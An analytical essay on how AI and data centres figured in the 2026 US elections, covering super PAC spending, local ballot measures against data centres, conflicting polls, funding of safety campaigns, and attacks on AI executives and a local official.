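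Bores lost the Democratic primary in June. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that Leading the Future, the industry network, spent more than $8.1 million against him, while Public First, a rival network that wants stronger safeguards, spent about $15 million for him. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so although Leading the Future could claim to have beaten a critic, voters did not choose a friend of the industry. Nobody can tell from the result whether Leading the Future's spending hurt Bores or whether having such an enemy helped him.

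The race also fits the populist story less well than Bores's supporters suggested. Public First has received large sums from Anthropic, one of the companies on the Humans First list, so AI money was spent on both sides, and most of it was spent on his. The same was true nationally. By Gage's count, super PACs that wanted stricter rules spent $44.4 million in the 2026 elections, compared with $27.9 million for those close to the industry.

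### A site, an owner and a bill

Most voters will never meet an AI executive, but some live near a data centre, a building full of the computers that train and run AI systems. Neighbours can hear its cooling fans and generators, and they worry about its use of water, land and electricity. Its developer may need a zoning change or a tax break from local government as well as a permit.

Suppose a woman in Ohio learns that a developer wants to build a data centre behind her street. She can find out which councillors will vote on the zoning, and when. She can go to the meeting, organise her neighbours, and collect signatures for a ballot measure if the council ignores them. All five links of the chain from worry to demand are within a few miles of her house. The cause of a rising electricity bill is harder to establish, since bills also depend on fuel prices and grid maintenance, but she doesn't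 have to settle that to oppose the building.

Some of the officials responsible for these decisions are elected specifically to make them. In Georgia, a five-member commission regulates electricity companies, and the effect of data centres on bills became a central issue in its elections. Democrats won two seats in 2025 and a third in November 2026, giving them control for the first time since 1996 (Ruddock, 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*).

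Campaigns against data centres sometimes target public institutions. In Ypsilanti, Michigan, residents have spent two years opposing a centre planned by the University of Michigan and Los Alamos National Laboratory, which will use it for nuclear weapons research. *Elected Officials Are Facing a Reckoning Over Their Collusion with Big AI*, an In These Times article by two campaigners, one of them from the area, describes the dispute. More than 100 families protested in August 2026. The local board then passed a six-month moratorium on large electrical works, and the water board said it would not supply data centres for up to a year. The university later confirmed that it would build anyway. The article presents the dispute as part of a national movement to "dump Big Tech", although the residents are opposing a public university and a government laboratory.

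### The votes of November 2026

On 3 November, voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, counts 21 of the 41 in Ohio and seven in Illinois. The measures differed a good deal:

- Granville, Urbana and three other Ohio communities banned data centres outright.
- Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury, also in Ohio, banned those that use more than 25 megawatts.
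- A Wisconsin community will require voters' approval for any development costing more than $450 million.
- Voters in Illinois and New Jersey answered advisory questions, which do not bind anyone.

The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects, including data centres.

Sources disagree about how many states voted. Trapnell and Gage give ten, while Ruddock gives thirteen, perhaps because she includes measures from earlier in the year. A Semafor report quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) gives more than 30 localities in nine states, but it appeared the morning after the vote. The result was lopsided whichever count is used, and in several Ohio towns the restrictions won more than 70% of the vote.

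Measures usually reach the ballot where opponents have already organised, so these 41 contests are not a representative sample of American towns. But national surveys suggest they were not unusual. In a May Gallup poll cited in Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026), seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre in their own community.

### How much AI counted in other races

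Democrats won both houses of Congress on the same night, and several of them had campaigned against data centres. In South Carolina, Annie Andrews beat a Republican senator she called "Data Center Darline", although Leading the Future's affiliates had spent $4.8 million to support the senator. In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) wrote that anger over data centres had helped Democrats win.

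Polls seem to disagree about how much AI influenced votes. In NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to Gage. But when the Republican polling firm Cygnal asked after the election what had driven people's votes, AI came last, at 1%. Cygnal's founder, Brent Buchanan, gave that figure at an event described in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026). Polls before the election were closer to Cygnal's. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites one in which fewer than 0.5% of voters named AI or data centres as their most important issue, and another in which 3% called AI the country's most important problem.

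Most of the gap probably comes from the questions, since a voter can have several major factors but only one most important issue. The NBC figure also combines AI with data centres, so the 56% would include a voter who cared only about her electricity bill. The figure is good evidence that the subject was on many people's minds, but not that it changed how they voted.

The day after the election, Hashim (2026) concluded in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI had not decided people's votes except in certain local races and ballot measures. That seems the most reasonable reading. Newsweek reported that 13 of the 15 House Republicans then known to have lost had records that favoured the AI industry, but this does not show that their records hurt them. Most Republicans lean that way on data centres, and many lost that night for other reasons. Newsweek would need to compare those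 who lost with Republicans in similar districts who kept their seats.

An issue can matter without deciding many votes, because politicians respond to what they think might lose them the next election. Hashim and colleagues report that the Democrats' campaign committee included AI and data centres in its suggested messages for almost half of the key House races. They also quote Brad Carson, who leads Public First, as writing in a post that politics is about "stitching together intense voters", even when each group is small.

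### Whether the target fits the risk

Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, said at the event Mills covered that voters "weren't really mad about any one very specific thing happening with AI". He said they felt that the world was moving faster and was less and less in their control. If he is right, data centres often stood in for this diffuse worry. They gave campaigners a concrete target, but voters could act against a data centre without doing much to address the worry.

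| Demand | Who can grant it | Closest structural risk | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject a data centre | A council or local voters | Power concentration, slightly | The company can build elsewhere |
| Refuse AI companies' donations | A candidate | Power concentration | Super PAC spending and lobbying |
| Replace a commission that regulates electricity | State voters | Power concentration, over energy | Who controls and inspects AI models |
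| Require outside audits of models | A legislature | Erosion of oversight | How government agencies use the models |

If a town in Ohio blocks a data centre, a benefits agency in Ohio can run the same software from a building in another state. Blocking the data centre doesn't make the agency's decisions easier to check or a forged recording easier to expose. The measures that Trapnell lists regulate the size, approval and review of buildings, but not what the computers inside are doing.

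The columnist Casey Newton similarly warned after the election that AI companies can move data centres to other states, other countries "or even into space" (summarised in Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms*, 2026). *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* (Revell, 2026) reports that analysts still expected strong spending on AI in 2027. A shortage of new sites could even help companies that already have plenty of computing power by holding back rivals that don't.

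This could change if moratoria affected enough data centres. According to Hashim, Goldman Sachs warned investors that short-term moratoria might affect about 45% of the planned growth in American data centre capacity. Delays on that scale would be expensive, and companies might offer concessions to avoid them. This is the populists' main reply. An earlier edition of Gage's guide calls the moratorium movement their main source of popular power, because slowing construction gives them time and attention to argue for wider rules. It adds that some in the same camp think moratoria are the wrong campaign.

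*AI populism's warning shots* (jasmi.news, 2026) accepts that moratoria may just push construction abroad, but argues that this objection misses why people support them. An illustrator has no say in how OpenAI trains its models, so she uses whatever leverage she can get. Hauser (2026), in *Taking AI Safety Seriously*, argues that safety advocates who believe humanity may die should accept blunt measures, as firefighters knock down part of a building to contain a fire. The comparison works only if the measure is aimed at the source of the danger, and a ban in Granville does nothing to stop a dangerous model in California.

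Conserve Ohio, a bipartisan group, supported measures in ten towns and won all ten. The campaigns left it with volunteers, lists of supporters and candidates who know its name. Nobody seems to have studied whether people who joined over noise and electricity bills would also campaign for model audits. A survey of members a year later could help to answer that question.

The best evidence for the reply would be a law that sets tough safety standards and mandatory tests for the most powerful models. Hashim predicts that Congress will pass one in the first months of 2027, partly because members are now less afraid of industry money. President Trump would still have to sign the bill. If the new Congress passes only limits on data centre construction, the critics of the strategy will have been mostly right.

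Gina Hinojosa, the new governor-elect of Texas, called during her campaign for a moratorium on data centres until the legislature could meet and pass restrictions. A temporary halt gives companies a reason to negotiate, which a permanent ban would not, because they would gain nothing by agreeing to other rules. The content of the restrictions matters a great deal, and in Texas the debate was mostly about electricity, water and tax.

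### Dividing the parties

Newsweek scored members of Congress on AI policy from 1 (most sceptical) to 5 (most favourable to the industry). The average Republican and the average Democrat were close on safety, jobs, regulation and national security, but far apart on data centres, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. Campaigners had made AI concrete by focusing on data centres, the issue that most divided the parties in Congress.

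Public First had tried to avoid this by supporting candidates in both parties. The Democrats it supported won, but most of the Republicans lost. A Republican who saw that result might reasonably conclude that supporting AI safety would not protect him.

Voters are less divided than their representatives. Ohio's bans passed by margins that required Republican support, and Ruddock says the organisers come from both parties. Some Republican politicians have noticed this agreement among voters. A super PAC that Trump supports attacked Democrats for their ties to data centres, and Florida's Republican attorney general advertised his lawsuit against OpenAI. This strategy risks dividing people by party, but so far the division is mostly among politicians in Washington.

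Broad alliances can also neglect the issue that brought them together. Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, argues against building a popular constituency for AI safety in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*. In *The flood*, he describes a safety group's ads against Representative Lori Trahan, who had co-sponsored a bill on advanced AI. The ads attacked the bill for overriding state laws and showed a candlelight vigil for dead children, but did not discuss whether the bill would make AI safer. Leading the Future's ads against Bores also avoided the subject.

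In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, Alex McCoy, who runs left-wing outreach for Humans First, calls this attitude a kind of "anti-politics". He argues that Congress will pass something on AI and that the groups that take part will shape it. He wants safety advocates to ally with people who already have power as workers, customers and voters. Leicht worries that negotiators will keep the allies' demands and drop the safety rules. Both could be right, since a campaign might need allies to get a law passed and then lose its own clauses in the bargaining.

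### Who pays for the campaigns

A campaign that attacks corporate money invites questions about its own funding. An organiser told Spitfire News that the Center for AI Safety had incubated Humans First, which calls itself a grassroots group. Critics have accused the centre of using warnings of extinction as a "smokescreen" for the largest AI companies, which would make Humans First a tool of the industry. The centre disputes the charge. From the right, The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* uses the same link to the centre to call Humans First a fake movement that effective altruists built to win over conservatives, and presents it as a plot against free speech.

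The funding doesn't show whether members mean what they say. Spitfire's reporter met several people in the church, among them a therapist whose patients were taking their dilemmas to chatbots and a student worried about finding a first job. The reporter didn't think they were being fooled. Johnston found in September that many of the most active online critics of safety groups' funding had industry ties.

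Some sympathisers object more strongly. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that the movement behind much AI safety work has grown too close to the companies. Daniel Filan, a researcher at METR, made the point in a survey that Transformer cites: if people very concerned about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, "you might think that something was going wrong". The Guardrails adviser would treat every leading company as an opponent. That is consistent, but campaigners would lose the help of the company that has spent most on supporting regulation. A less damaging remedy would be for each group to publish its donors before somebody else does.

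### When the target is a person

In the early hours of 10 April 2026, somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters and reportedly found a document in his bag with the names and home addresses of other AI executives. He had written about existential risk and posted 34 messages in an online forum run by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development. Within 48 hours, police arrested two more people over shots fired at the same house. They had no known connection to him, and nobody was hurt in either attack.

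A week or so earlier, Ron Gibson, a councilman in Indiana who had recently approved a data centre project in his district, had woken to 13 gunshots and found a note on his doorstep that read "NO DATA CENTERS". People can object lawfully to a local decision, but they also know who made it and, in a small town, where that person lives.

PauseAI condemned the attack on Altman and all violence, but many strangers on Reddit and Instagram cheered the attack. Transformer suggests that the safety community helped bring this about by raising the alarm before building a movement that could turn fear into political action. It also suggests that organising gives angry people something better to do, and points to decades of climate activism that did not lead to the violence one might have expected. This is plausible, but one writer's impression of another movement is weak evidence, and the 20-year-old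 had already found a campaign group.

Campaigners can control their own language. The Center for AI Safety parted with its public engagement director, John Sherman, soon after hiring him, when clips emerged in which he said that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. Sherman said he regretted the words. The Bores campaign and the ballot measures show that a campaign can target a super PAC or a planning application. An organiser who wants to hold a councilman responsible can publish his vote and the date of the next election without publishing his address.

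### The industry as scapegoat

The industry's defenders say that critics blame AI for problems it didn't cause. Before the election, groups close to the industry argued that people did not dislike AI enough for it to shift votes, and that safety groups would take credit for victories they hadn't won. The first claim was largely correct. Data centres also bring construction work, investment and property tax. When Gibson told a meeting that the project in his district would create 300 jobs over three years, the audience kept booing.

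The jasmi.news post supports part of this complaint. It calls AI a "perfect political bogeyman" because nobody knows where the technology is heading, so politicians can use it to justify whatever they already wanted. Mamo's voters, who were angry about no single thing, fit that description, as does the research on enemyship, in which people who felt they had little control exaggerated an enemy's power.

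But the companies helped make themselves a target. One of Bernie Sanders's most popular videos about AI consists largely of executives describing the jobs AI will replace and the dangers it may bring. Nathaniel Persily of Stanford Law School said at the event Mills covered that such warnings had reinforced a distrust of technology companies that began with social media.

Whether "scapegoat" is fair depends on the accusation. A candidate who blames data centres for the price of groceries is scapegoating them. Criticising the Texas sales tax exemption for data centres is different, because legislators chose to grant the companies this exemption and its cost is approaching a projected $3.3 billion. James Talarico, the state's new senator-elect, campaigned to end it. The companies can still argue that the exemption brings in more than it costs.
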